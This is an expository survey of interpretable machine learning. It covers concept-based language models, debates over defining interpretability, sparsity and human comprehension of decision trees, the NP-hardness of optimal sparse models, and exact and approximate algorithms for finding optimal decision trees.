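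They then asked the language model Qwen2.5 to write out its reasoning along with a prediction, and measured whether the prediction depended on that reasoning. The violation score was consistently above 0.8, and they concluded that the written reasoning is largely independent of the information behind the prediction. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurement, which compares gradients. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning and see whether the prediction changes.

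Steerling-8B, a language model designed around concepts, did much better. Its developers supplied labels for about 33,000 of these concepts. The violation fell below 0.1 when the researchers kept only the 500 or so most active labeled concepts. The researchers acknowledge that even 500 are difficult for a person to inspect. When they forced the model to depend on just 16, its predictions got worse.

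For the main experiment, they trained five small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One was ordinary. The other four also predicted which of 623 concepts were present and used a linear formula to turn these predictions into scores for the next token. Three of the four had a residual, an extra component that can draw on information outside the concepts.

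The researchers compared the models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They also edited concepts by hand to see how much the predictions changed.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.21 million | Baseline | Not applicable |
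| Concepts only | 4.92 million | More than 10 times the baseline | Strong |
| Unconstrained residual | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the baseline | About a third of the concepts-only model's |
| Steerling-like | 6.07 million | Within a small factor of the baseline | Weakest |
| Isolated residual | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four concept models | About twice the unconstrained model's |

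The group designed the isolated residual themselves. They train the concept part as if the residual did not exist, and the residual then learns whatever the concept part gets wrong. This keeps the residual from taking over the concepts' role, and switching it off after training leaves the concept part unchanged. Training also encourages the whole model to respond to a changed concept as the concept part would. When the researchers switched on a set of related concepts, the model more than doubled the probability of the matching tokens.

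### Does interpretability still cost accuracy?

The researchers say their most important finding is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They say their language models match ordinary ones without compromising interpretability.

Their own mathematics shows where a cost comes from. Concepts are computed from the input, so they can't contain more information about the right answer than the input does, and they usually contain less. Restricting how the model combines them can lose more. In symbols, with I for the amount of information about the answer,

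I(prediction) ≤ I(concepts) ≤ I(input).

The experiment confirms this, since the model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary one. The residual recovered most of the loss by using information that the concepts leave out, which the dependence premise was meant to rule out. Suppose the concept part gives a wax fruit an apple score of +2 for its shape and size, and the residual subtracts 3 because of its texture. The model correctly answers "not an apple", but a user who looks only at the concepts will expect it to answer "apple".

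The low perplexity therefore depends on the residual, which the full guarantee of interpretability doesn't cover. With the residual off, perplexity rises to about that of the concepts-only model. The design is still useful because it shows exactly how much of a prediction the concepts account for, and changing a concept has a predictable effect. But the experiment doesn't show that the same predictions can be both as accurate as an ordinary model's and fully explained by concepts.

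The claim to match ordinary models is also somewhat overstated. In the detailed results, residuals close only "most of" the gap, and the isolated-residual model has 43% more parameters than the ordinary one. All five models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a commercial system.

None of this proves that a trade-off is unavoidable. If a few concepts contain everything relevant to a task, a model that uses only those loses nothing, and the Broward County data may be such a case. We would have to study datasets to find out how often this happens, because it doesn't follow from a definition.

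### The case against a universal definition

Many researchers doubt that this project can succeed. According to Barbiero and colleagues, Murphy (2023), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, claimed that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". They trace this view to the fact that interpretability depends on the user and the task. Spelled out, the argument runs:

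1. Whether a model is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it, and people differ.
2. It also depends on the task.
3. A universal mathematical definition would have to give one verdict on each model, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose.
4. Therefore no such definition can be right for everyone.

It is hard to deny that interpretability depends on the user, and the formal theories accept this. A student and a researcher can disagree about how interpretable the same model is. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) calls the person assessing a model its "judge" and treats that person's assessment as subjective.

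Tasks differ too. For example, the insurance requirement that prices change smoothly would not help in classifying photographs. The search for a single definition has a precedent in philosophy. Kim (2021), in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, recalled that philosophers of science spent decades proposing single models of explanation, starting with Hempel's in 1942, before context-dependent theories appeared. She doubts that anyone will find a single best model of explanation that ignores context.

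The third step is the weak one, because a definition can be exact and still take the user as a parameter. "12 is a multiple of 4" has a precise meaning even though being a multiple is relative to another number, and "this model is interpretable to this nurse for this task" could be precise in the same way. Barbiero and colleagues give essentially this answer in their position paper, where three of the four symmetries refer to a human user. *The Standard Interpretable Model* compares a change of premises to a change in Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but equally consistent geometry.

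This reply refutes the argument as stated, but much of the disagreement remains in the choice of premises. Barbiero's group has itself changed its definition, from one condition in 2025 to four in January 2026 and three in June. The single condition in 2025 was that the user can predict the output, and it is not among the current three. The group lists whether its current premises are complete as an open question.

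People can also accept a premise but disagree about what satisfies it. The language models in the experiment count as manageable because they combine concepts linearly, but they have 623 concepts, and the researchers consider 500 hard to inspect in Steerling-8B. A linear formula of that size is close to the 1,000-coefficient linear model that fails Lipton's test of simulatability.

Someone must also find out what the user's concepts are and what she can reason about. The position paper takes this information as given. Its imaginary student can think only in weighted sums, but a real student could learn the rule "one or the other, but not both" in a minute. Concepts can be as difficult to identify as abilities. People mostly agree on which of two apples is larger, but two doctors may disagree on which of two patients is frailer, and the same doctor may answer differently a week later.

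The language-model experiment did not address this problem. An automatic procedure chose and labeled the 623 concepts, so the alignment scores measure how well the models agree with that procedure, not with people. The mistakes that Moondream2 and Qwen2 made about shades of red are a good reason to check such labels by hand.

The researchers argue that once the premises are fixed, analysts can test the formal properties without a user study. This works for checking whether the output depends only on the concepts, for example. Fixed premises are not enough to test alignment, because that test compares the model's concepts with a person's and is only as reliable as the record of what that person thinks. The formal theory can still make disputes more productive, because two people who disagree about a model could use it to find out whether they have different users in mind, mean different things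 by a concept, or have made a mathematical mistake.

### Definitions based on form alone

Another way to avoid measuring users' concepts is to leave meaning out of the definition. For physics, Gambhir and colleagues treat interpretability as mainly a property of the model's form, regardless of the data or the scientific background. In their view, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1.0 in SI units, although only the first value describes our universe. They allow that special values can matter, since setting a parameter to zero, for instance, can remove a term and make a model simpler.

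They compare interpretability to description length, the length of the shortest complete description of a model. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* reaches a similar position from its objection about tools, and equates interpretability with the simplicity of all of a model's assumptions.

The two approaches disagree about whether three short rules that use meaningless features are interpretable. Under *The Standard Interpretable Model*, they are not, because the user doesn't share the rules' concepts. Gambhir and colleagues could call them interpretable but not explainable, since their form is simple but nobody can connect it to existing knowledge. This distinction suits physicists, who often find a compact formula before they know what its terms mean.

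A definition based on form still depends partly on the user. Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability user-defined and describe it in terms of a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe the model. Description length also depends on the language used, since a physicist can write in one line of tensor notation what would take a beginner a page. Still, anyone who fixes the language can measure length without asking people what they mean by "round". Counting a model's rules, leaves or nonzero coefficients is a crude way to measure description length.

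## Sparsity as a stand-in, and why the best sparse model is hard to find

Most algorithms for building interpretable models make no use of a definition of interpretability. They minimize a count instead, such as the leaves of a tree, the rules in a list or the nonzero coefficients of a linear model. For trees and lists, Rudin writes the objective as

error rate on the training data + λ × size.

This is the general formula for interpretable machine learning, with size as the penalty and λ (lambda) in place of C. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces training error by at least one percentage point.

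Suppose two trees make predictions for the same 1,000 patients. The smaller tree gets 120 of them wrong and the larger one 90.

| Tree | Error rate | Penalty at λ = 0.01 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 9 leaves | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The smaller tree has the lower total despite its 30 extra mistakes. At λ = 0.005 the larger tree has the lower total, 0.135 against 0.14, and at λ = 0.006 the two tie. An analyst can use cross-validation to find the λ that predicts best, but that value may not suit a reader. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) counts whole mistakes instead of error rates, which makes the choice easier to picture. With 1,000 patients, λ = 0.01 means that each leaf adds as much to the total as ten mistakes.

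*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) proves that the penalty also limits how many leaves the best tree can have and how small they can be. With λ = 0.01, as before, a tree with a single leaf that always predicts the more common label is wrong at most half the time, so its objective is at most 0.51. A tree with 52 leaves has an objective of at least 0.52 even if it makes no mistakes, so the best tree never has more than 51. Each leaf must also classify at least 1% of the patients correctly, because otherwise merging it with its neighbor would lower the objective. A disease that affects 0.5% of patients can therefore never have a leaf of its own, even if one question identifies it perfectly. This could be dangerous in a hospital, and it happens because the objective treats all mistakes as equally bad.

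### Do people find smaller trees easier?

Rudin's main argument for sparsity is that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. Rudin and colleagues add that a sparse model makes it easier to check for typing errors and to work out how the prediction would change if one input were different. The memory limit is only loosely relevant to a tree on paper, since a reader can follow one path without remembering the others. Studies of people using trees provide better evidence.

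*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) describes a 98-question survey about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds, a subject chosen because everyone would know it. The 69 respondents were researchers, staff and students in computing, and 52 finished the survey. Respondents classified animals, worked out what would have to change to put an animal in another class, checked statements against a tree and looked for unusual properties. They also rated how hard 11 trees were to understand.

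The average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They correlated at 0.57 with the tree's depth (the number of questions on its longest path) and at 0.17 with the number of branches at each question. When respondents compared a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10, over 90% found the smaller one easier.

The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only 11 averages, which hide disagreements between people. No tree in the survey had more than 11 leaves, and on average people rated every tree as easier than "difficult to comprehend". Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to large trees. The study is good evidence that people find trees with 4 leaves easier than trees with 10, but little evidence of how they would compare 50 with 100. Extra leaves also made people slower without clearly making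 them less accurate.

How far down the tree a person had to go to answer the question affected speed the most, more than the number of leaves. In the classification task, going deeper made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the question as significantly harder in 16. People also preferred a colored diagram to plain text by an average of 2.31 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.92 for trees with 4 leaves over trees with 10.

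It is less clear whether people prefer shallow trees. *Measuring Interpretability for Different Types of Machine Learning Models* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2018) used a questionnaire and a linear regression to relate people's understanding of models to three structural features. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2018 study found trees with fewer leaves more interpretable, and deep, sparse trees more interpretable than shallow ones with the same number of leaves. Piltaver and colleagues found no such preference for depth. They showed people two trees with 9 leaves each, one of depth 2 and the other of depth 4, and the average rating was almost neutral. Only 29% saw more than a slight difference, and those people were about evenly split over which tree was better.

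A possible explanation is that depth helps when the common cases have short paths. In a balanced tree with 8 leaves, everyone answers three questions. In an 8-leaf tree as lopsided as a rule list, people answer about two on average if half of those remaining get their prediction at each question, though a few answer seven. The average is higher than in the balanced tree if hardly anyone gets a prediction early. Piltaver and colleagues accordingly recommend putting the most common cases near the top. Both trees have 8 leaves, so the usual objective does not distinguish between them.

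One could also replace the count with a measure fitted to people's performance. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, researchers trained people to use decision trees to spot patients who needed further tests for cancer, then built a model that uses a tree's characteristics to predict how well people will understand it. When the researchers used this model to choose trees for a second dataset, on Crohn's disease, people understood the trees better and classified patients more accurately.

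### What the count misses

A model's size depends on how its features are encoded. The data for the three-rule recidivism list might have separate yes-or-no columns for being 18 to 20, being 21 to 23, being male, having two or three prior offenses and having more than three. A tree that makes the same predictions as the list would have to split on all five, so it would need at least six leaves. If an analyst adds one column for "man aged 18 to 20" and another for "aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors", three splits and four leaves are enough. At λ = 0.01 the penalty falls from 0.06 to 0.04, although the predictions are identical and a reader has just as much to understand.

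In an extreme case, the analyst could add a column containing a neural network's output. The tree "if the network's score is above 0.5, predict arrest" has only two leaves, but nobody could explain its predictions.

Leaf counts also don't measure whether features mean anything to the reader. Piltaver and colleagues showed people the same tree with meaningful feature names and with random ones. The average preference for meaningful names was 1.54 on the scale from −3 to 3, not far below the preference for 4 leaves over 10. This probably understates the problem for real models, because renaming a feature can't help if it has no meaning.

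A model can also be too simple to be convincing. Rudin and colleagues cite Elomaa and Freitas, who argued that people resist very simple accounts of complex relationships. For loan decisions, Rudin and colleagues suggest combining several small models, such as one for the length of an applicant's credit history and another for past defaults, in a larger one. The result would have more parts than a single short tree, but it might match how a loan officer already thinks.

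Rudin and colleagues therefore don't equate sparsity with interpretability, but they still see a good reason to optimize it. Finding the smallest model that reaches a given accuracy gives people a useful baseline for seeing how much complexity they are adding for other reasons.

### How many trees there are

The obvious method is to try every tree. Suppose there are p yes-or-no features, and let N(d, p) be the number of trees with at most d questions on any path. A tree is either a single leaf or a question about one of the p features, followed by two smaller trees that can use the remaining p − 1. So

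N(d, p) = 1 + p × N(d − 1, p − 1)², with N(0, p) = 1.

This ignores the predictions at the leaves, which are easy to fill in, because the best prediction for a leaf is the most common label among the rows that reach it. For 20 features the formula gives:

| Maximum depth | Number of trees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 8,001 |
| 3 | about 941 million |
| 4 | about 8.4 × 10^18 |
| 5 | about 2.6 × 10^38 |

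A computer that checked a billion trees per second would take about 265 years to check every tree at depth 4. Heile and colleagues give the same number of trees for depth 4 and credit it to Hu and colleagues. One version of the paper by Hu and colleagues gives 9.2 × 10^28 instead, which is probably a mistake, since the formula above matches that version's number for depth 3.

There are far fewer rule lists. If each rule has one or two conditions, 20 features give 210 choices of conditions for each rule, and Hu and colleagues count about 1.9 billion lists of up to four rules. The same computer could check them all in two seconds. Trees are harder to search because every branch can have its own subtree.

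Numerical features make the search much larger, because a tree can split age at 25, at 26 or anywhere else. *RS-ORT* (2025) gives the example of a dataset on concrete with 1,030 rows and eight numerical features, where even trees of depth 2 allow up to 1.39 × 10^11 combinations of features and thresholds.

But a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. There are 2.4 × 10^18 ways to order 20 names, yet a computer can alphabetize them almost instantly, because it only has to compare names two at a time and no later comparison overturns an earlier one. Finding the best tree is harder because a question that looks best when it is chosen can turn out to be a bad choice once the rest of the tree is in place.

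### How a greedy method goes wrong

Popular tree-building methods such as CART and C4.5 do nothing to avoid this danger. They find the single question that best separates the labels, split the rows by the answer, and repeat on each part. They may prune the tree afterwards, but they never change an early question.

The following 16 rows show how this can fail. The label y is 1 when exactly one of the features x1 and x2 is 1, a relationship called XOR ("exclusive or"). Each combination of x1 and x2 has four rows, and a third feature, x3, equals the label in three of them.

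| x1 | x2 | Label y | Rows with x3 = 0 | Rows with x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A greedy method that may use at most two questions per path proceeds like this:

1. It tries x1. Each half of the data contains four rows with label 1 and four with label 0, so the question is useless on its own. The same is true of x2.
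2. It tries x3. Among the eight rows with x3 = 1, six have label 1, and among the other eight, six have label 0. Predicting the majority on each side gives 4 mistakes in 16, so the method chooses x3.
3. It looks for a second question among the eight rows with x3 = 1. If it asks about x1, each half has three rows with label 1 and one with label 0, so there are still two mistakes. Asking about x2 is no better, and neither question helps on the other side.

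The greedy tree gets 25% of the rows wrong. The best tree of depth 2 splits on x1, then on x2 in both branches, and classifies every row correctly. At λ = 0.01 its objective is 0.04, because it has four leaves. The greedy tree's objective is 0.27 if it stops at two leaves and 0.29 if it grows to four.

The greedy method goes wrong because of the feature x3. Without it, x1 and x2 would be equally useless as first splits, and a method that picked either one anyway would find the perfect tree at the next step. With x3 at the top, a greedy tree needs a third level to reach zero errors, and it then has eight leaves instead of four. More generally, Hu and colleagues write that after a bad early split, a greedy algorithm can use many later splits trying to correct it.

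These rows are artificial, but Garey and Graham showed in 1974 that greedy trees can be arbitrarily larger than optimal ones (cited in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024). A greedy method that looked two questions ahead would solve this example, but it could still fail on a similar one built from an XOR of three features.

Rudin and colleagues point out that the user of a greedy method also can't tell how far its tree is from the best one. Someone who got a 25% error rate on the 16 rows might conclude that small trees can't fit these data and switch to a black box, when in fact the search had failed to find a better small tree.

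### Proofs that the problem is hard

A cleverer method might avoid these traps and still be fast. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers think none exists.

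Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that one formulation of the decision tree problem is NP-hard, after people had put much effort into looking for an efficient algorithm. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) states a modern version of the problem, which is to find a tree with at most s questions that makes at most t mistakes on a given dataset. It also gives hardness results for versions in which the tree's shape is fixed in advance. According to *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025), it is NP-hard even to decide whether any tree of a given size or depth fits a dataset.

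Minimizing the objective with λ is no easier if λ can be any number. Suppose there are n rows and λ is below 1/n². A tree never needs more than n leaves, so using fewer leaves always lowers the objective by less than 1/n, the amount that one mistake adds. The best tree is then the smallest among those with the fewest mistakes, and an algorithm that could always find it would also solve the NP-hard problem.

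Linear models have a similar problem. Del Pia, Dey and Weismantel (2020), in *Subset Selection in Sparse Matrices*, write it as

minimize ‖Mx + cμ − b‖, with at most σ nonzero entries in x.

Here M holds the features, b the labels and x the coefficients, while cμ is usually a constant added to every prediction. Once the features are chosen, ordinary least squares quickly finds the best coefficients. But there are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 features out of 100. In 1995 Natarajan proved that the reverse problem, reaching a given accuracy with as few nonzero coefficients as possible, is NP-hard.

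The best sparse model is hard to find because features can be correlated. If no two were, one could measure how much each feature contributes and keep the best σ. But two correlated features may carry the same information, or be much more useful together than apart, so ranking features individually can select the wrong set.

### Is a nearly smallest tree easier to find?

For most readers, a tree with 12 leaves would do almost as well as one with 10. NP-hardness of finding the smallest tree leaves open whether it is easy to find one that is only slightly larger, or twice as large. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that this is hard too. Their setting is as follows:

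- An unknown function f takes n yes-or-no features, and some decision tree with s leaves computes it exactly. The number s grows at most in proportion to n.
- The algorithm can ask for the value of f on any input it likes. It also receives random examples, with their correct labels, from some distribution D.
- With high probability, it must produce a tree with at most C × s leaves that disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.

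They show that if NP ≠ RP, then for every constant C > 1 there is some ε > 0 for which no polynomial-time algorithm can do this on every such f and D. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time if they may sometimes miss a "yes" but never give a false one. The assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP but widely accepted. The same three researchers had earlier proved the case C = 1, in which the tree must be as small as possible.

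This result is stronger because it holds even for algorithms that can query any input, and an algorithm with only a fixed dataset has less information. Query access also makes the result relevant to post-hoc explanation. A company that owns a neural network can run it on any input, and may want to convert it into a readable tree. Even if a small tree would reproduce the network perfectly, no fast method is guaranteed to find one close to it in size and accuracy.

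The proof starts from the problem of finding the smallest set of junctions on a road map that touches every road. It is NP-hard even to tell a map that needs only k junctions from one that needs slightly more, say 1.1 × k. Koch and colleagues turn each map into a function whose smallest tree grows with the number of junctions needed. An algorithm that always found trees very close to the smallest size could therefore tell the two kinds of map apart.

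This rules out only very good approximations, so the proof amplifies the gap by taking an XOR of several separate copies of the function, which multiplies the tree sizes. In the 16-row example, x1 and x2 each need a tree with two leaves, and their XOR needs four. If one function needs a tree 1.1 times as large as another, the ratio grows to 1.1^8, or about 2.1, with eight copies of each, and to more than 10 with 25 copies. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that a smaller tree must make more than a few mistakes.

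The theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for people who accept more errors, since the permitted error ε depends on C, or for people who accept much larger trees. An algorithm that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989 takes roughly n^(log s) steps and may produce a tree with about that many leaves. With 20 features and a smallest tree of 16 leaves, that is 20^4, or 160,000 leaves (ignoring constants), too many for a person to read. Koch and colleagues say that nobody has since improved on the size of its trees.

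These results also apply only if the output has to be a tree. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that many hardness results concern problems that are easy when any kind of predictor is allowed. One of its examples resembles a very simple scoring system, where each feature is worth one point or none and the total determines the prediction. Pitt and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can always learn a predictor of that form unless RP = NP. An algorithm that may output other kinds of predictor can efficiently learn to make the same predictions, so the computational difficulty in such cases comes from requiring the readable form.

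### What this means for a real dataset

NP-hardness describes the worst case. The proofs construct datasets that encode difficult puzzles, such as the one about roads, and a hospital's records may look nothing like them. Rudin says theoretical hardness does not mean the problems can't be solved, and reports that CORELS found and certified its best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Van der Linden and colleagues say the newest algorithms for optimal trees can handle hundreds of thousands of rows.

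Keeping λ fixed also limits the size of the best tree. At λ = 0.01 it has at most 51 leaves, or 50 questions, however large the dataset is. The number of such trees grows no faster than a constant times p^50, so checking them all takes polynomial time, but this is impractical because even at p = 20, p^50 is about 10^65. The hardness proofs therefore depend on trees that can keep growing, whereas people who want a readable model are looking for a small one.

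A polynomial-time guarantee can be just as misleading. Del Pia and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for sparse regression when the feature table has a special structure. In one of the simplest cases, with 20 features that never overlap and one that may overlap with all of them, their bound is on the order of 20^12 least-squares problems, or about 4 × 10^15. Trying every subset of the 21 features takes about two million least-squares problems.

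Unless P = NP, the proofs rule out an exact method that is fast on every dataset. Each method will run out of time or memory on some datasets, and the number of rows doesn't reliably predict which ones. Rudin and colleagues say that the running time of optimal tree methods often grows exponentially with the number of features. Numerical features are especially slow to handle because these methods usually need a separate yes-or-no column for each possible threshold. A dataset that contains every age from 18 to 70 needs 52 columns for age alone. An analyst can get an answer much sooner by giving the algorithm only five age thresholds, but any proof of optimality then covers only trees that use those five.

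## Searching for optimal decision trees and what optimality gains

Exact search often finishes within seconds or minutes when the tree is small enough to read, although no exact method is likely to be fast on every dataset. Whether exact search is worth running depends on how much better the best tree is than the one a greedy method builds almost instantly.

### How exact search works

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with 20 yes-or-no features, and wants the best decision tree with at most four questions on any path. There are about 8.4 × 10^18 candidate trees. The fastest exact methods combine dynamic programming with branch and bound to avoid checking them one at a time. Dynamic programming builds the solution to a problem from the solutions to smaller ones, and branch and bound discards candidates that provably can't be the best.

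Dynamic programming works here because the two sides of a tree are independent. Once the first question is "Is the patient over 60?", the best subtree for the older patients doesn't depend on the subtree for the younger ones. The algorithm can solve each side separately and add the costs. Let V(D, d) be the lowest objective for a group of patients D when each path may have at most d more questions. Then

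V(D, d) = the smaller of λ + mistakes(D)/n and min over f of [V(D with f, d − 1) + V(D without f, d − 1)].

The first option is to stop and predict the more common label. Here, mistakes(D) is the number of patients in D with the other label, and n is the total number of patients. The second option is to ask about the feature f that gives the lowest total. When d = 0, only the first option remains.

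Different orders of questions often lead to the same group. Patients over 60 with hypertension are the same people whether the tree tests age or blood pressure first, so the algorithm stores the solution for each group and reuses it. In the hospital example, there are about 1.9 million ordered sequences of up to four questions and answers. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) gives a formula for the largest possible number of different groups, which here is 1 + 40 + 760 + 9,120 + 77,520 = 87,441.

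Bounds reduce the work further. At λ = 0.01, a leaf adds 0.01 plus its error to the objective. Splitting it creates at least two leaves, which together add at least 0.02 even if they make no mistakes. The algorithm therefore never needs to split a leaf with an error of 0.01 or less, which is up to ten mistakes because errors are shares of all 1,000 patients. If a leaf has eight mistakes, leaving it unsplit adds 0.018, and the algorithm can skip every possible subtree below it. If it has 30, leaving it unsplit adds 0.04, and the algorithm has to keep searching because a good split might add as little as 0.02. In *Literati*, Upadhya and Cohen (2026) prove a version of this rule for trees that allow more complicated questions, such as whether a patient is under 20 or over 60.

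The algorithm can also reject a question before solving the subtrees below it. Suppose a tree that starts with age has an objective value of 0.15, where lower is better. For trees that start with sex, the algorithm has so far proved that the men's subtree adds at least 0.11 and the women's at least 0.05. Any tree that starts with sex therefore has a value of at least 0.16, so sex can't be the best first question.

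Some of these lower bounds come from patients with identical features. If 12 of 30 such patients have the less common label, every tree makes at least 12 mistakes on them. The search ends when the lower bound for the whole problem equals the objective of the best tree found, which certifies that the tree is optimal.

### From integer programs to STreeD

In 2017 Bertsimas and Dunn expressed the search for the best tree as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable might record whether the second question uses age, and another whether patient 312 ends up in the third leaf. A general-purpose solver then looks for the best values. The program grows with the number of patients, and van der Linden and colleagues report that this approach didn't reach a proven optimum on larger problems.

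CORELS, from the same year, used branch and bound designed for rule lists. Hu and colleagues applied similar bounds to trees in 2019, and GOSDT (2020) made that search faster and extended it to more objectives. MurTree (2022) replaced the penalty on leaves with hard limits on depth and the number of questions, and added a fast routine for the last two levels of a tree. Dynamic programming was already used for trees in 2007, but these later programs added much stronger bounds and better ways to store solved groups.

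STreeD (2023) generalizes this approach by identifying which objectives let an algorithm solve subtrees separately. These include objectives that treat some mistakes as worse than others, which could help with the rare disease that gets ignored when every error counts the same. The first exact algorithms could handle a few hundred rows, while STreeD can handle hundreds of thousands.

### Exact near the root, greedy near the leaves

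Most of the groups in an exact search come from the lower levels of the tree. With 20 features and five questions per path there are up to 583,569 groups, but only 801 of them arise after two questions or fewer. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do much more harm near the root than near the leaves, where fewer patients and fewer remaining questions leave less to gain from a perfect choice. Their algorithm, SPLIT (2025), therefore concentrates on the top of the tree. With a lookahead of two levels, it works like this:

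1. It considers every combination of questions in the top two levels. For each group of patients below them, it builds a greedy subtree and records the cost.
2. It uses dynamic programming and bounds to find the top questions with the lowest total cost, assuming that everything below them is greedy.
3. It removes the greedy subtrees from the winning tree, of which there are at most four, and replaces each with an optimal one.

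Looking ahead one level is enough for the 16-row XOR data, where a greedy method starts with the misleading feature x3. If the tree starts with x1 and the second question is chosen greedily, it makes no mistakes, compared with four if it starts with x3. SPLIT would therefore start with x1 or x2.

Babbar and colleagues report that SPLIT is more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with negligible loss in performance. They also prove that its tree never does worse on the training objective than a fully greedy tree built with entropy (a standard measure of how mixed the labels are) under the same limits. But SPLIT doesn't certify that its tree is optimal, because it chooses the top questions as if the subtrees below them were built greedily.

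*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to much larger problems. The method searches over first questions, completes each candidate tree greedily and keeps the best. It then repeats this search for each question further down the tree. It built trees of depth 8 on datasets with up to 60 million rows, which none of the exact methods tested could do in the time allowed. The method guarantees an optimal tree only at depth 2. At depth 3, on 42 small datasets where an exact solver had found the optimum, its training accuracy was 0.58% lower on average. A depth-8 tree can have 256 leaves, so working at this scale helps accuracy more than readability.

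### Numerical features and interrupted searches

Most exact methods need yes-or-no features, but ConTree (2025) searches over the original numeric values and can consider every threshold. It saves time because a small change in a threshold can't change the result by much.

Suppose the best tree so far makes 120 mistakes, and the best tree that starts with "Is the patient over 50?" makes 140. Changing the threshold to 52 moves 15 patients from one side to the other. Zou and colleagues prove that the lowest possible number of mistakes can then change by at most 15, so it can't fall below 125. The algorithm can skip this threshold and every other one that moves no more than 20 patients.

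ConTree is still slow on deeper trees, and a user who stops it early may get a poor result. It finishes the left side of a tree before starting on the right, so an interrupted search can return a tree with a well-optimized left side and a crude right side. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, gave ConTree ten minutes per run on 16 datasets and compared it with the greedy method C4.5. ConTree had lower test accuracy than C4.5 on eight of the datasets at depth 5 and on eleven at depth 6. The gap was worst on a dataset of dry beans, where ConTree's depth-6 trees were right 58.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% for C4.5's.

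Kiossou and colleagues' own algorithm, CA-ConTree, is an anytime method, which finds a decent tree early and keeps improving it while it runs. It ranks features and thresholds as a greedy method would and starts from the top-ranked choices. It then tries trees that depart from the ranking once, then twice, and so on. Given enough time, it covers the whole search space and finds an optimal tree. With the same ten minutes, it beat C4.5 on 13 of the 16 datasets at depth 5 and on nine at depth 6. They still recommend ConTree for proving that a shallow tree is optimal.

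These results show that the output of an exact algorithm isn't always optimal. If the algorithm runs out of time, it returns a tree without a proof of optimality, and that tree can be worse than a greedy one.

### The junction-tree method

*An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (Tu and Fan, September 2026) again writes the problem as a set of linear constraints, but avoids the whole-number variables that make mixed-integer programs slow. A linear program allows fractions and is much easier to solve. The usual difficulty is that its best solution may be meaningless, such as a tree whose first question is half about age and half about sex.

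Tu and Fan solve this by describing a tree through overlapping groups of positions. A tree of depth 3 has room for seven questions, with one at the top, two below it and four at the bottom. Each group consists of one bottom question, its two leaves and the questions above it, so there are four groups. For each group, the program lists every possible combination of choices and how much it adds to the objective. Neighboring groups must use the same choices for the questions they share. Tu and Fan prove that, with these constraints, at least one best solution is always a whole tree.

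The number of variables depends on the number of features and the tree's depth, but not on the number of patients. With 100 features and depth 3, the plain version has four million variables. Finding the best bottom question for each combination of questions above it, and then merging the outer groups into their neighbors, reduces this to 20,000.

The fastest version, column generation, starts with the combinations from a single tree. It solves this small problem, searches for omitted combinations that could lower the objective value, adds them and repeats. The same calculations give a lower bound on the objective value of any tree. When that bound equals the value of the best tree found, that tree is proven optimal.

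Tu and Fan tested 11 datasets at depths 2 to 5, with and without a penalty of 0.01 per split, giving 88 settings. Each run had a nominal limit of ten minutes. BendersOCT, in the table below, is a stronger successor to the 2017 mixed-integer program.

| Method | Certified at depths 2 and 3 (of 44) | At depth 4 (of 22) | At depth 5 (of 22) | Total (of 88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BendersOCT | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
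| GOSDT | 41 | 10 | 7 | 58 |
| MurTree | 44 | 19 | 10 | 73 |
| STreeD | 44 | 21 | 12 | 77 |
| Junction tree, column generation | 44 | 22 | 19 | 85 |

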